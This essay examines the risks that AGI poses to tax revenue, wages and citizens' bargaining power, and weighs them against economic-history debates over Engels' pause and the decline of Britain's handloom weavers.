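# Economic risks of AGI: lost tax revenue, stagnant wages and weaker citizens

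## The three risks and how they connect

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically valuable work at least as well as people. No such system exists yet, but economists and AI governance researchers have begun to ask how it would affect public finances, pay and the standing of ordinary citizens. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) warn in *Token Taxes* that AGI could erode governments' tax bases, lower living standards and disempower citizens.

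Their paper argues for a levy on the use of AI models, and its two versions differ on how severe the risks could be. In March 2026 they wrote that the risks make the 40-year stagnation of wages in the first industrial revolution "look mild in comparison". The economic historian Robert Allen named that stagnation Engels' pause. In the later version, for the machine learning conference ICML, they wrote that the risks mirror the stagnation and are not inevitable.

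A tax base is the income, spending or property that a government taxes. Petrol, for example, is part of the base of fuel duty, and British drivers are steadily switching to electric cars. The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official fiscal forecaster, expects fuel duty to bring in almost nothing after the mid-2040s (*Fiscal risks and sustainability*, 2026). The fear is that AGI could similarly shrink wages, a far larger tax base.

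Living standards depend largely on real wages, meaning pay adjusted for prices. An employee who gets a 3 per cent rise in a year when prices go up by 5 per cent has taken a real pay cut of about 2 per cent. Irwin and colleagues offer less argument for the risk of stagnant wages than for the other two risks. They mention it in the abstract, but the body of the first version has headings for fiscal crisis, disempowerment and inequality between countries, and none for pay.

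Disempowerment means losing bargaining power, which is a group's ability to get what it wants because others would lose something if it withheld its work, taxes, votes or obedience. A plumber has more bargaining power as the only one answering calls about a leaking ceiling on a Sunday night than on Monday morning, when ten others are available. Citizens as a group have long had strong bargaining power because employers needed their work and governments needed their taxes.

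Definitions of AGI differ in how much work they cover. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* uses the term "transformative AI" for machines, including robots, that can do essentially all such work, from accounting to roofing. The difference between "most" and "essentially all" matters because an economy that still needs people for a tenth of its work still has a labour market.

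AI in late 2026 falls short of both definitions, though the gap is shrinking. On a test of 240 real freelance projects, the best AI agent matched or beat the paid professional on 16.1 per cent by July, up from 2.5 per cent eight months earlier, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The research group Epoch AI tried models on its own staff's tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported an average score of 65 per cent for the leading models in October. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six newer and older models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

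### From the workplace to the treasury to the ballot box

A bakery that adds £1,000 a day to the value of its flour and electricity, and pays its bakers £600 of that, has a labour share of 60 per cent. The other 40 per cent, the capital share, goes to whoever owns the ovens and the shop. National income divides in the same way. If the owner installs a machine that does the bakers' work, the £600 shrinks and the owner's share grows. If that happens across the economy, the national labour share falls.

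It need not happen across the economy. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) uses a framework by the economist Daron Acemoglu, in which AI can affect work in several ways at once. AI that substitutes for workers lowers the labour share. AI that makes workers more productive raises their pay, but the effect on their share is unclear because the return on capital rises too. AI may also create new tasks for people, which raises the share. The OBR estimates that over ten years about 10 per cent of the British labour force could be exposed to substitution, while AI could help a further 30 per cent in their work. It also notes that the British labour share has stayed near 55 per cent of GDP since the mid-1980s, even as computers and the internet arrived.

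That record is evidence against the first step, but it comes from technologies that left people plenty to do. A machine that can do essentially all work can do the new jobs too. The only work left for people would be work that customers specifically want a human to do, and Korinek and Lockwood accept that this demand might survive. They write that displacement "is not a certainty" even with extremely capable machines.

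If the labour share falls, whether the British treasury loses revenue depends on effective tax rates. An effective tax rate is the tax someone actually pays divided by the income it is paid on, after deductions and exemptions. For example, a person who earns £40,000 and pays £8,000 in tax has an effective rate of 20 per cent. In its long-term projection, the Office for Budget Responsibility puts the average effective rate at 46 per cent on wages and salaries and 27 per cent on profits. Every £100 that moves from wages to profits therefore reduces tax revenue by about £19. The AI systems that replace workers owe no tax themselves, because they are not taxable persons under existing law (*Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

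Raising the tax rate on wages cannot replace the lost revenue for long. Korinek and Lockwood prove that as the capital share of output approaches one, the most a government can raise from taxing labour, as a share of output, approaches zero. This is because even a 100 per cent tax cannot collect more than total wages, which shrink towards zero relative to output.

But governments can change what they tax. A consumption tax such as VAT applies to household spending, whether the money came from a wage or a dividend, and Korinek and Lockwood would shift the main tax burden to consumption. Governments could also tax profits more heavily, but firms may move some profits offshore, and some profits may never arise. According to Wenger (2026), in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, the loss of American federal revenue depends partly on whether firms can charge monopoly prices for AI.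 If competition pushes the price down to cost, buyers benefit from cheaper goods and firms have little profit to tax. The fiscal risk therefore applies to current tax systems, and its size depends on how fast governments can rebuild them.

People who lose their jobs pay less tax and claim more support, so government revenue falls as spending rises. In *The future of tax policy*, a shorter account for general readers, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect payroll taxes to fall relative to GDP while retraining and transition support cost more. This would not happen if displaced workers soon found comparable work, or if income from other sources, such as savings invested in AI companies, replaced their lost pay. At present, few households own enough capital for that.

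The last step is political. Irwin and colleagues expect a state that can no longer live on taxes from work to live on AI capital instead. They argue that governments would then lose their incentive to look after citizens, as they say has happened in rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil. But citizens also vote, and a government that doesn't need their income tax still has to win the next election. Lost revenue would therefore disempower citizens only if votes draw much of their force from the economic weight of the people who cast them, so that elections would become hollow or disappear once that weight was gone. A budget model can't settle whether this is true.

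The political step also shows that a government could deal with the first two risks without dealing with the third. It could tax AI companies heavily, balance its budget and pay every citizen a comfortable income. That would make up for the lost revenue and the falling living standards, but citizens would still have lost the leverage that came from being needed, and the companies that fund the state would have gained some. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on AI use as a remedy for all three risks, yet by their own reasoning a state that depends on such revenue tends to stop listening to its citizens.

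### A smaller share can be a larger amount

Much of the alarm about the labour share, and much of the reassurance, comes from treating a share of income as if it were a sum of money. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, start from the identity that links the two:

average wage = labour share × output per worker

Suppose output per worker is £60,000 and the labour share is 60 per cent, so average pay is £36,000. Automation then cuts the labour share to 40 per cent. If output per worker doubles to £120,000, average pay rises to £48,000. If output per worker only reaches £75,000, average pay falls to £30,000. Output per worker would have to reach £90,000 for average pay to stay at £36,000. To keep pay constant, output per worker has to grow by the same factor by which the labour share shrinks, so if the share fell to a tenth of its old level, output per worker would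 have to rise tenfold.

The United States was on the good side of that line up to 2019. Its labour share fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019, but real wages grew. Autor and Kausik argue that the fall helped wages grow. In their model, a lower labour share reduces wages directly, by giving workers a smaller share of output, and raises them indirectly, because machines do more and output grows. They estimate that the indirect effect is larger in the United States and in all eleven other rich countries they studied, and that the declining share accounted for about 16 per cent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

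There are good reasons not to apply this result to AGI. The model assumes competitive markets. If the labour share falls because firms have gained market power, wages should drop with no compensating gain, according to the paper. The formula also divides by employed labour, so if half the workers in a country lost their jobs, the average wage among the rest could still rise. And in the model, the wage is zero when the labour share is zero, so a falling share must eventually stop raising wages. The American data end with workers still receiving more than half of national income, far from an economy in which machines do nearly everything.

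At the British effective tax rates above, a shift of ten percentage points of GDP from wages to profits would lower public revenue by about 1.9 per cent of GDP. If revenue started at 38 per cent of GDP, the economy would have to be about 5 per cent larger to raise the same number of pounds, which would take less than four years at an ordinary growth rate of 1½ per cent a year. Growth can therefore make up for the revenue lost to a modest fall in the labour share, at least if public spending grows more slowly than the economy.

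Some government spending does not keep pace with the economy. American law ties the pensions of people who have already retired to prices, so those pensions shrink relative to GDP as economic growth speeds up. According to World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, this is one reason an extra half a percentage point of annual productivity growth from AI would leave American federal debt 39 percentage points of GDP lower after thirty years than it would otherwise be, though debt would still rise considerably. Support for people without work is different, because the automation that produces the growth would also increase the number of claimants.

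### A bad few decades or a new normal

People who predict mass displacement and people who dismiss it are often talking about different periods. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026) models a transition in which AI displaces 10 per cent of the American workforce and, separately, a hypothetical economy in which it displaces all human labour. Price and Suresh conclude that the transition would hit the federal budget as hard as a recession, even if displaced workers look for new jobs and find them at similar pay. Governments know how to handle a recession by borrowing, paying benefits and waiting for wages and tax receipts to recover. Under full displacement, wage tax revenue would never recover, so waiting would only add to the debt.

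Computer models can produce either outcome, depending on what the modeller assumes about new work. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the labour share dips while AI spreads, then recovers to a level that depends on how many new tasks people find. Once the simulated economy has matured, the share ranges from about 40 per cent when few new tasks appear to 67 per cent when many do. The supply of new tasks is an input, so we cannot use the simulation to predict which outcome to expect. It does show that a steep fall during the transition is weak evidence about where the labour share will settle.

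Korinek and Lockwood distinguish two stages after AGI. In the first, people produce little but still do most of the consuming, so a tax on household spending can fund the state. Later, autonomous AI systems might use a growing share of output for their own expansion, for instance to build data centres and power plants. That share would be neither paid out as wages nor spent by households, so consumption taxes would fail for the same reason wage taxes had. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the AI systems' capital directly. They present this later stage as a hypothetical, useful for testing tax systems against an extreme case.

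A transition that brings forty years of flat wages lasts a worker's whole career. Still, the distinction between a transition and a permanent loss separates the two wordings that Irwin and colleagues chose. British wages did eventually rise with output, so risks that mirror the industrial revolution would be long and painful but temporary. For the industrial revolution to look mild by comparison, the damage would have to go deeper, last longer or never end. The case for a permanent loss depends on machines also being able to do the new work, which the power loom could not.

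## Britain from 1780 to 1850: output grew faster than wages

In 1845 Friedrich Engels published a book on the English working class that described industrialists growing rich while their workers stayed poor. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) checked this account against modern estimates of British output and pay, and found it largely right about the decades before 1845. Output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900 real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123 per cent compared with 90 per cent.

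Shorter periods narrow the standstill to the years after 1800. These are Allen's annual growth rates:

| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Average pay, adjusted for prices, did not rise for thirty years, although output per worker was growing more than twice as fast as in the late eighteenth century. The profit rate (a year's profits divided by the value of the capital that earned them) rose from about 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 per cent by the mid-nineteenth, then stayed roughly level until the First World War. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent to about 50 per cent and did not return to its old level until around 1900.

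The data behind these figures are sparse. Historians had estimated British GDP for only five of the years between 1760 and 1860, and Allen interpolated the rest. He also had no direct record of total profits, so he calculated them by subtracting wages and land rents from GDP. Any error in wages therefore causes a proportionally larger error in profits. If wages are 60 per cent of GDP and profits 20 per cent, overestimating wages by 5 per cent makes profits look 15 per cent smaller than they were.

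### Why profits rose first

Allen's explanation starts from the claim that machines and workers were poor substitutes for each other in most of the economy. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when production needs capital and labour in fixed proportions, such as one cart per driver. Allen puts it at about 0.2 for Britain in 1810. Substitution was difficult because much of the country's investment went into housing and streets for a growing urban population, and new mill workers needed housing whatever the wage. In most trades, employers also had only one kind of tool they could buy.

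In his model, output depends on capital, land and "effective labour", which is the number of workers multiplied by their efficiency. Inventions that double efficiency have the same effect as doubling the number of workers without adding buildings or machines. Capital becomes scarce, so an extra pound of it earns more. Because labour is a poor substitute for capital, the owners of capital take a larger share of national income, and wages stay flat even though each worker produces more.

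To end the scarcity, somebody had to save and invest. Surviving household budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing. Allen estimates that capitalists saved 19.6 per cent of their profits and landlords 13.8 per cent of their rents, which gives:

investment as a share of income = 0.196 × profit share + 0.138 × rent share

Britain would invest 6.7 per cent of its national income if profits and rents each made up 20 per cent of that income, and 9.2 per cent if profits made up 40 per cent and rents 10. The actual investment rate rose from about 6 per cent in 1760 to 11 per cent in the 1830s and 1840s. On this account, the country could build the capital its new technology required only after income had shifted towards people who saved. By mid-century the capital stock had caught up. It then grew as fast as effective labour, and further inventions raised wages along with output.

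Allen chose the model's rate of technical progress to match GDP, so its fit to output isn't evidence for the model. Its fit to wages is better evidence, because he gave it income shares for only 1770 and 1860, and it still reproduced the timing of the wage standstill and recovery. When he reran the model without the faster productivity growth, it produced neither growth nor a rise in inequality. When he removed population growth instead, wages kept up with output for almost the whole period, since there were fewer new people to house and equip. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising strongly, so population growth can't have caused the standstill alone.

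### How to measure a wage from 1800

To build a real-wage series, a historian collects pay from account books and similar records, averages it across occupations, and divides the result by a price index for what workers bought. Historians can disagree about every step.

Estimates of real wages depend on how the price index weights different goods, because their prices did not all move together. Suppose bread doubles in price while cloth halves. The cost of living rises by 40 per cent for a family that spends 60 per cent of its budget on bread and the rest on cloth, but by only 10 per cent for one that spends 40 per cent on bread. The same money wage therefore looks much worse with the first set of weights. Charles Feinstein, whose 1998 series is the standard pessimistic one, and Gregory Clark, the leading optimist, disagreed largely over the price index. *Pessimism Preserved* (2007) combines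 what Allen judged the best parts of both indices into a third, which came out much closer to Feinstein's.

The choice of occupations is a less obvious problem. Feinstein averaged the earnings of manual workers only. To cover clerks, shopkeepers and others, Allen raised the whole series by 14 per cent, assuming that their earnings lead over manual workers never changed. If that lead widened, average pay grew faster than he says.

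Estimates of annual income also depend on how many days people worked. Most surviving records give a daily rate, which historians have usually multiplied by 250 to get a year's income. A labourer on 20 pence a day earns 5,000 pence in 250 days and 6,000 in 300, so a longer working year could raise incomes by a fifth with no change in the daily rate. In *Unreal wages?*, Humphries and Weisdorf (2018) instead used 6,800 payments to unskilled men in England who were hired by the year, and added an estimate for their board and lodging. Comparing this yearly pay with day rates, they inferred that the working year grew from under 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the industrial revolution. This assumes that workers moved freely between yearly and daily hiring, so that both brought in the same annual income. A day labourer who couldn't find work in January would have earned less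 than their series implies.

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts compared the results for 1780 to 1840 in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020):

| Series | Pay | Prices | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | Average earnings of manual workers | Own cost-of-living index | 12% |
| Allen | Feinstein's earnings | Index combining Feinstein's and Clark's | 18% |
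| Humphries and Weisdorf | Yearly pay with board and lodging | Cost of a fixed basket of goods | 35% |
| Clark | Day wages | Own cost-of-living index | 46.5% |

Crafts estimates that output per worker rose by a little under 40 per cent over the same sixty years. Workers got a small part of that gain on Feinstein's figures and more than all of it on Clark's. According to DeLong (2023), in *The Hinge of Human History*, Clark estimates that English real wages were about 50 per cent higher in the 1860s than a century earlier, and that the economy grew more slowly than most historians think. Together, Clark's estimates imply that workers were the main beneficiaries of the industrial revolution.

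Allen's reply is fairly damaging to the second half of that argument. Clark estimated national income partly from rents on newly let charity land. When prices were rising, as they were during the Napoleonic Wars, new rents exceeded the average rent, so Clark probably overestimated national income in 1801 and underestimated its growth afterwards. Estimates made at the time are also closer to the conventional figure. Allen found that even Clark's wage series contains a pause, though a milder one. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer Clark's wage data, or Humphries and Weisdorf's, to Allen's, and used Allen's series to test Allen's conclusions.

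### Crafts's objection

Crafts first corrected two figures. By Allen's own method, output per worker grew by 39 per cent between 1780 and 1840, not the 46 per cent Allen printed. Wages grew by 18 per cent in the series Allen used, while the 12 per cent figure was Feinstein's original one. These corrections alone make the gap much smaller than the one later writers quote.

His main objection concerns which prices belong in which calculation. A worker in a cotton mill cares how much bread and rent the wage will buy. The mill owner cares how much cloth has to be sold to pay it. If cloth gets cheaper and bread doesn't, a constant money wage buys the worker no more food but costs the owner more cloth. Crafts calls pay measured against the cost of living the real consumption wage, and pay measured against the price of everything the country produces the real product wage. Only the product wage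 can show what happened to labour's share:

labour share = real product wage ÷ output per worker

When Allen wrote in 2009 there was no annual price index for British output, so he used consumption wages for both purposes. In 2015 Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published one, and with it Crafts calculated the following, with 1770 set to 100 in the first three columns:

| Year | Output per worker | Consumption wage | Product wage | Labour share of GDP |
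|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 61.0% |
| 1800 | 113.8 | 109.3 | 104.2 | 55.8% |
| 1820 | 115.9 | 111.6 | 112.2 | 59.0% |
| 1830 | 124.7 | 114.3 | 124.3 | 60.7% |
| 1840 | 143.9 | 127.1 | 139.8 | 59.2% |
| 1850 | 154.3 | 148.9 | 165.3 | 65.3% |

Labour's share dipped in the late eighteenth century and then recovered, during the very decades in which Allen had it falling. In terms of what wages could buy, workers did lag behind output, but the reason was mostly prices. Autor and Kausik's identity for the average wage needs a third factor here:

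consumption wage = labour share × output per worker × (price of output ÷ cost of living)

For 1770 to 1840 the factors are roughly 0.97, 1.44 and 0.91, which multiply to 1.27. About three-quarters of the shortfall in wages came from the cost of living rising relative to the price of British output, and a quarter from a lower labour share.

The table also shows that there was little extra output to share. Fifty years after the patents on Arkwright's spinning machine and Watt's steam engine, output per worker had risen by 16 per cent. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4 per cent of the workforce. Steam added about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1800 and 1830, compared with 0.41 points between 1850 and 1870. Meanwhile, the population was growing by 1.13 per cent a year. Crafts estimates that population growth this fast would have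 cut real wages by about a quarter in the economy of earlier centuries, so a 12 per cent gain by 1820 was not such a bad result.

Profits grew from 17 per cent of national income in 1770 to 31 per cent in 1860, but the share going to land rents fell by almost as much. Factory owners gained at the expense of landowners, while labour's share ended about where it began. Crafts concludes that the period is not a historical example of rapid technical progress cutting labour's share.

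The objection about prices does not affect one of Allen's earlier calculations. He divided money wages by money GDP, which requires no price index, and still found that labour's share fell from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841. But this result depends on older GDP estimates. In 2019, Allen used tables of each social class's income that people had compiled during the period, and found a labour share of 56.6 per cent in both 1798 and 1846, which supports Crafts on labour's share.

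His case is stronger on what wages could buy. Even in Crafts's figures, the consumption wage rose by 27 per cent between 1770 and 1840 while output per worker rose by 44 per cent, and the falling price of exported cotton didn't help workers' families afford more food. The profit rate also rose in both accounts, though less steeply in Crafts's. The distinction between wages' share of GDP and what wages could buy is useful for assessing the risks from AGI. A treasury that taxed wages would have lost little revenue relative to GDP in these decades, because wages kept their share, but workers' living standards still lagged behind output.

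### Height, health and hours

Some of the extra income came from extra work. Hans-Joachim Voth, another economic historian, estimates that the working year during the industrial revolution was as long as 330 days. If the working year grew by a fifth between 1780 and 1840, the 35 per cent rise in yearly income that Humphries and Weisdorf found would mean that income per day worked rose by only 12.5 per cent. Allen did not adjust for longer working years, and he accepts that part of the productivity growth he measured may have come from people working harder.

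Adult height roughly reflects food and illness in childhood. British men who reached adulthood between 1825 and 1850 averaged about 172 centimetres, and those who reached it between 1850 and 1875 about 169, according to figures compiled by the economist Robert Fogel. The shorter men were children from the 1830s to the 1850s, when by most accounts wages had begun to rise. Such figures come largely from military recruits, and some of the fall may reflect who enlisted, since an army may attract shorter men when civilian jobs pay well.

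Towns were dangerous, and a family that moved to Manchester for better pay took a serious risk with its children's lives. Edwin Chadwick's 1842 sanitary report gave an average age at death of 17 for labourers and their families in Manchester, against 38 in rural Rutland. Those numbers exaggerate the difference somewhat, because a fast-growing town has many small children and so many child deaths. But life expectancy at birth doesn't have this flaw, and Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimate that in the largest provincial cities it fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to about 29 in the 1830s.

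Many of those children worked. The Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills and limited those aged nine to twelve to 48 hours a week. In the 1851 census, about 37 per cent of boys and 20 per cent of girls aged ten to fourteen had a recorded occupation. Families often needed their wages. Humphries and Weisdorf estimate that an unskilled man could not support a wife and three children at a respectable standard on his own pay until the nineteenth century.

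Women and children also lost work to machines early on, a loss that an index of men's wages does not measure. O'Connor's 2026 Financial Times column, *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?*, cites research by Benjamin Schneider on hand-spinning, which had employed nearly one in six women and children, or 8 per cent of the whole population. Machines eliminated the occupation in little more than fifty years. Many of the women found only seasonal farm work, and some found none.

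### What the episode can tell us about AI

AI companies and their critics both cite Engels' pause, which has brought an academic dispute about price indices into the newspapers. In December 2025 Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, attacked the comparison with AI. Atkinson (2025), in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, blames slow wage growth on war debts, bad harvests and productivity growth below 0.4 per cent a year, which left too little new output for workers or owners to capture. This is close to Crafts's argument, and most of it is sound history. But it is less reassuring about AI than Atkinson suggests, because if the steam engine's slow spread protected labour's share of income, we can't infer from the episode what a technology that spreads quickly would do.

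The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) is more careful on this point. It also relies on Crafts, and adds that the number of Britons in work grew from 4.5 million to 12 million between 1760 and 1860, so machines did not make labour redundant. It reports that since 1300 income per person in the world's leading economy has never grown faster than about 2.5 per cent a year for long, and that job losses have accordingly been gradual. Mass unemployment caused by AI would be unprecedented, but The Economist does not call it impossible. It suggests watching America for growth above 2.5 per cent together with weak wages, soaring profits and heavy job losses in many industries.

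It also claims that the average employer paid workers "reasonably fairly", and blames politicians for fighting wars and putting tariffs on grain. Crafts's data fit the point about food prices well, but they don't show that employers paid fairly. A steady labour share means only that employers as a group did not take a growing share of income, and the share they started with could already have been unfair.

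O'Connor thinks both sides are wrong to focus on wages. The wage data are patchy, and Britain then had no universal suffrage, legal trade unions or modern welfare state, so there is little reason to expect pay to behave the same way now. The most bitter conflicts of the period were also often about health, hours, security and independence rather than pay. These are good reasons not to use the wage data to forecast AI's effects, but weaker reasons not to study why wages eventually rose, since the explanation may or may not apply today.

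Allen's explanation of how the pause ended does not fit AI well. In his model, production needs both capital and labour, so investment ends the pause by making workers scarce again. Caixin's *恩格斯停顿会重演吗？* ("Will Engels' pause recur?", 2026), a Chinese essay by Li Jia and Zhang Dandan, points out that AI can replace labour as well as assist it. If people use AI mainly to do existing tasks more cheaply, investing more in it could hold wages down. The essay also suggests the pause could be shorter, because modern capital markets can raise money for data centres much faster than mill owners could save for mills. But computing power and electricity are scarce, chips lose value quickly and few people own them, so the returns may go to fewer people than in the 1830s.

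### When the pause ended, and why

Writers who agree that there was a pause date it differently. Allen's best-known comparison covers 1780 to 1840, although his real-wage series is completely flat only from 1800 to 1830. His earlier working paper, *Capital accumulation, technological change, and the distribution of income*, dates the rise in inequality to 1800–1840. The Economist and the Financial Times both use 1790 to 1840. Irwin and colleagues mention forty years of stagnation, which would fit either 1790–1830 or 1800–1840. MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026) describes wages as largely flat from the late 1700s into the 1820s. Humphries and Weisdorf apply the term to the period from about 1650 to 1830, when wages in earlier series stagnated while GDP per head grew. Crafts would use the term, if at all, only for the brief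 dip in labour's share of income in the late eighteenth century.

The dates of the wage stagnation limit which events could have ended it. Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, the tariffs on imported grain, in 1846, and cheap American wheat arrived in quantity after 1870. Some historians credit these events with much of the rise in real wages, and The Economist's emphasis on food prices is consistent with that view. Allen accepts that cheap grain and emigration helped, but his model includes neither and still produces rising wages after 1860, though with larger errors than before. He concludes that the main cause was capital catching up with technology.

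In Crafts's account, wages rose because productivity growth picked up, so there is less of a turning point to explain. Output per worker grew by 0.31 per cent a year between 1800 and 1830 and by 0.92 per cent between 1830 and 1860, with the largest gains from steam still to come. Clark has even less to explain, since his figures show workers gaining well before 1840. Humphries and Weisdorf trace the rise in yearly incomes back to the late sixteenth century, with a serious setback during the wars with France after 1792, and attribute much of the rise to people working more days a year.

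Researchers at the MIT Stone Center add a condition that Allen's model leaves out. They argue that new technology raises pay when it creates new tasks or new demand elsewhere in the economy, and when workers have enough power to claim part of the gain. Nineteenth-century Britain did create new tasks. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) calls the creation of new tasks the reinstatement effect, and machines taking over old work the displacement effect. Crafts cites Allen's count of lower-middle-class families, which rose from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846, or from 8.6 to 15.4 per cent of all families. Few of the new lower-middle-class jobs can have gone to handloom weavers, whose money wages fell by nearly three-quarters between 1805 and 1830.

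## The handloom weavers: lost earnings and failed petitions

A cotton weaver in the 1790s usually worked at home. A manufacturer supplied the yarn, collected the finished cloth and paid by the piece. Machines had recently made yarn very cheap. According to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024), spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours early in the eighteenth century and 300 hours by about 1795. All that yarn still had to be woven by hand, because no machine could yet do it profitably.

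The number of handloom weavers grew from about 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, according to Allen's *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2017). He estimates that between 1793 and 1817 they earned on average 93 per cent more than they would have if their pay had kept its old ratio to a building labourer's. The trade was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so many people took it up. Farmers had to raise wages to keep their labourers. An 1828 account in the Modern History Sourcebook describes people putting windows into old barns and cart-houses to make room for looms.

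This boom created work for weavers, and economists often cite it as proof that a machine in one trade creates work in the next. It created much less work for the hand-spinners. According to Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, 34 per cent of the 1,563 parishes that answered a government survey in 1834 reported little or irregular work for women, and 14 per cent reported none.

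### Most of the fall came before the power loom

The statistician George Henry Wood compiled the standard figures for the cotton industry in 1910, and Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce them. There were 240 old pence in a pound.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Their average weekly pay | Cotton factory workers, all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | no figure | 60,000 |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240 pence | 90,000 |
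| 1820 | 240,000 | 99 pence | 126,000 |
| 1831 | 240,000 | 75 pence (1830) | 187,000 |
| 1839 | 135,000 | – | 259,000 |
| 1847 | 53,000 | – | 277,000 |
| 1862 | 3,000 | – | 452,000 |

The early counts are rough, and Allen's figure for 1792 is lower than Wood's for 1788. Weekly pay varied widely between weavers, and some of the evidence comes from petitioners, who had a reason to exaggerate. But several independent sources agree that earnings collapsed. Weavers told a parliamentary committee in 1835 how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a week's pay had bought. The average across the four foods fell from 281 pounds in weight in 1797–1804 to 103 pounds in 1818–25.

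Handloom weavers' weekly pay fell by 141 pence between 1806 and 1820, and by another 24 pence in the 1820s. About 85 per cent of the drop therefore came by 1820, when the mills employed only 11,000 weavers and Britain had 14,150 power looms. By Allen's figures, each loom ran at about the pace of a good handloom weaver, but for 12 to 14 hours a day. Together the looms therefore did the work of perhaps 20,000 to 25,000 people, or about a tenth of the trade, which is too little to explain a 59 per cent pay cut.

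The more likely cause is that too many people were weaving. War repeatedly cut off export markets, and when it ended in 1815, discharged soldiers needed work. Piecework added to the glut of cloth, because weavers had to weave more to pay the rent when their rates fell. In the good years some weavers had earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. By the 1830s they were reportedly working 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week, for a fraction of that. The older history *The Industrial Revolution* also says that machinery did not cause the distress during the wars, and that low pay delayed the power loom because employers would save little by adopting it.

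Allen argues nearly the opposite, that high pay led to the power loom. William Horrocks's loom of 1802 averaged 35 passes of the shuttle a minute over the working day, while a good weaver managed 65. It could compete because hand-woven cloth was expensive. A standard piece cost about 300 pence in 1800–17, and at that price a power loom needed only 33 passes a minute to break even, if the mill also had a machine to prepare the yarn. If weavers had earned no more than before the boom, the piece would have cost 245 pence and the loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute, which engineers reached only around 1820. Allen's best evidence is from Ulster, where linen weavers' wages were so low that employers kept them on handlooms through the 1840s. Power weaving grew quickly there only after the Famine had reduced the workforce and raised wages. The two arguments are compatible, since high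 pay could make the machine worth inventing and low pay could then slow its spread.

After 1820 the power loom became the main threat. By the mid-1820s, a boy minding two power looms could make up to fifteen times as much cloth as a weaver working at home. Britain had at least 100,000 power looms by 1833. Handloom weavers' pay could no longer recover in good years, because any increase made their cloth more expensive than mill cloth.

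### Why they stayed, and what became of them

In 1820 a cotton factory worker earned 124 pence a week, a quarter more than a handloom weaver. Yet 56,000 people had joined the handloom trade since 1806, compared with 36,000 who had joined the factories. The mills did not have enough places, and for weaving their managers preferred women and children, whom they could pay less and found easier to control. A middle-aged man had few other options, because Lancashire had no other booming trade and the enclosure of common land had made it harder to go back to farming.

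Many weavers also disliked what the mills offered. At home the whole family worked together, with small children winding bobbins and older ones watching for faults, and they chose their own mealtimes. In *The Making of the English Working Class*, the historian E. P. Thompson described entering a mill as a fall in status, from a man who set his own pace to a "hand". The historian David Landes called the weavers' refusal to enter the mills obstinacy. Both views are partly right, but preference can't have been the main reason weavers stayed at their handlooms before the 1820s, because there were so few factory jobs to refuse.

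Cotton factories later created jobs, but too few to replace those lost, and they often hired different people. Between 1831 and 1847 the handloom trade lost 187,000 workers and the factories added 90,000. Total employment in cotton fell from 427,000 to 330,000 and did not pass its earlier level until around 1860. Weavers' children had the best chance of a factory job, since early factories employed mostly women and children. Those who kept weaving by hand were very poor. In the 2016 version of his paper, Allen estimates that by mid-century a building labourer in Lancashire earned three to four times as much as a hand weaver.

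Thompson believed the trade died out partly because weavers died early. Other historians dispute his timing and explanation. According to the Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’*, surprisingly few researchers have checked the archives, so nobody knows how many weavers found other work and how many died poor.

### Petitions, strikes and riots

Weavers asked Parliament for a legal minimum wage, and many of their employers agreed with them. *The Industrial Revolution* quotes a witness who told a parliamentary committee in 1808 that the leading manufacturers of Bolton generally wanted one. An employer who paid a decent rate risked losing customers to one who didn't, and a minimum would have bound them both. The Commons rejected the proposal that year, and weavers went on strike. In 1813 Parliament repealed the Elizabethan law that had allowed magistrates to set wages. The radical mill owner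 John Fielden revived the minimum wage proposal in 1835, but it failed again. By about 1840 the official view was that weavers needed help to leave a decaying trade, and that charities should provide it.

A minimum wage would have protected weavers who kept their work, at least for a while, but it would not have reduced the number of people looking for work. Allen's calculation also suggests that, by raising the price of hand-woven cloth, it would have made slower power looms profitable, so the mills would probably have replaced the weavers sooner.

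Under the Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800, magistrates could jail weavers and other workers for up to three months for agreeing with one another to demand higher pay. The 1800 Act also banned agreements between employers, but the government did not enforce that part. Acemoglu and Johnson cite reports that mill owners in the same area agreed not to hire anyone who had left another mill.

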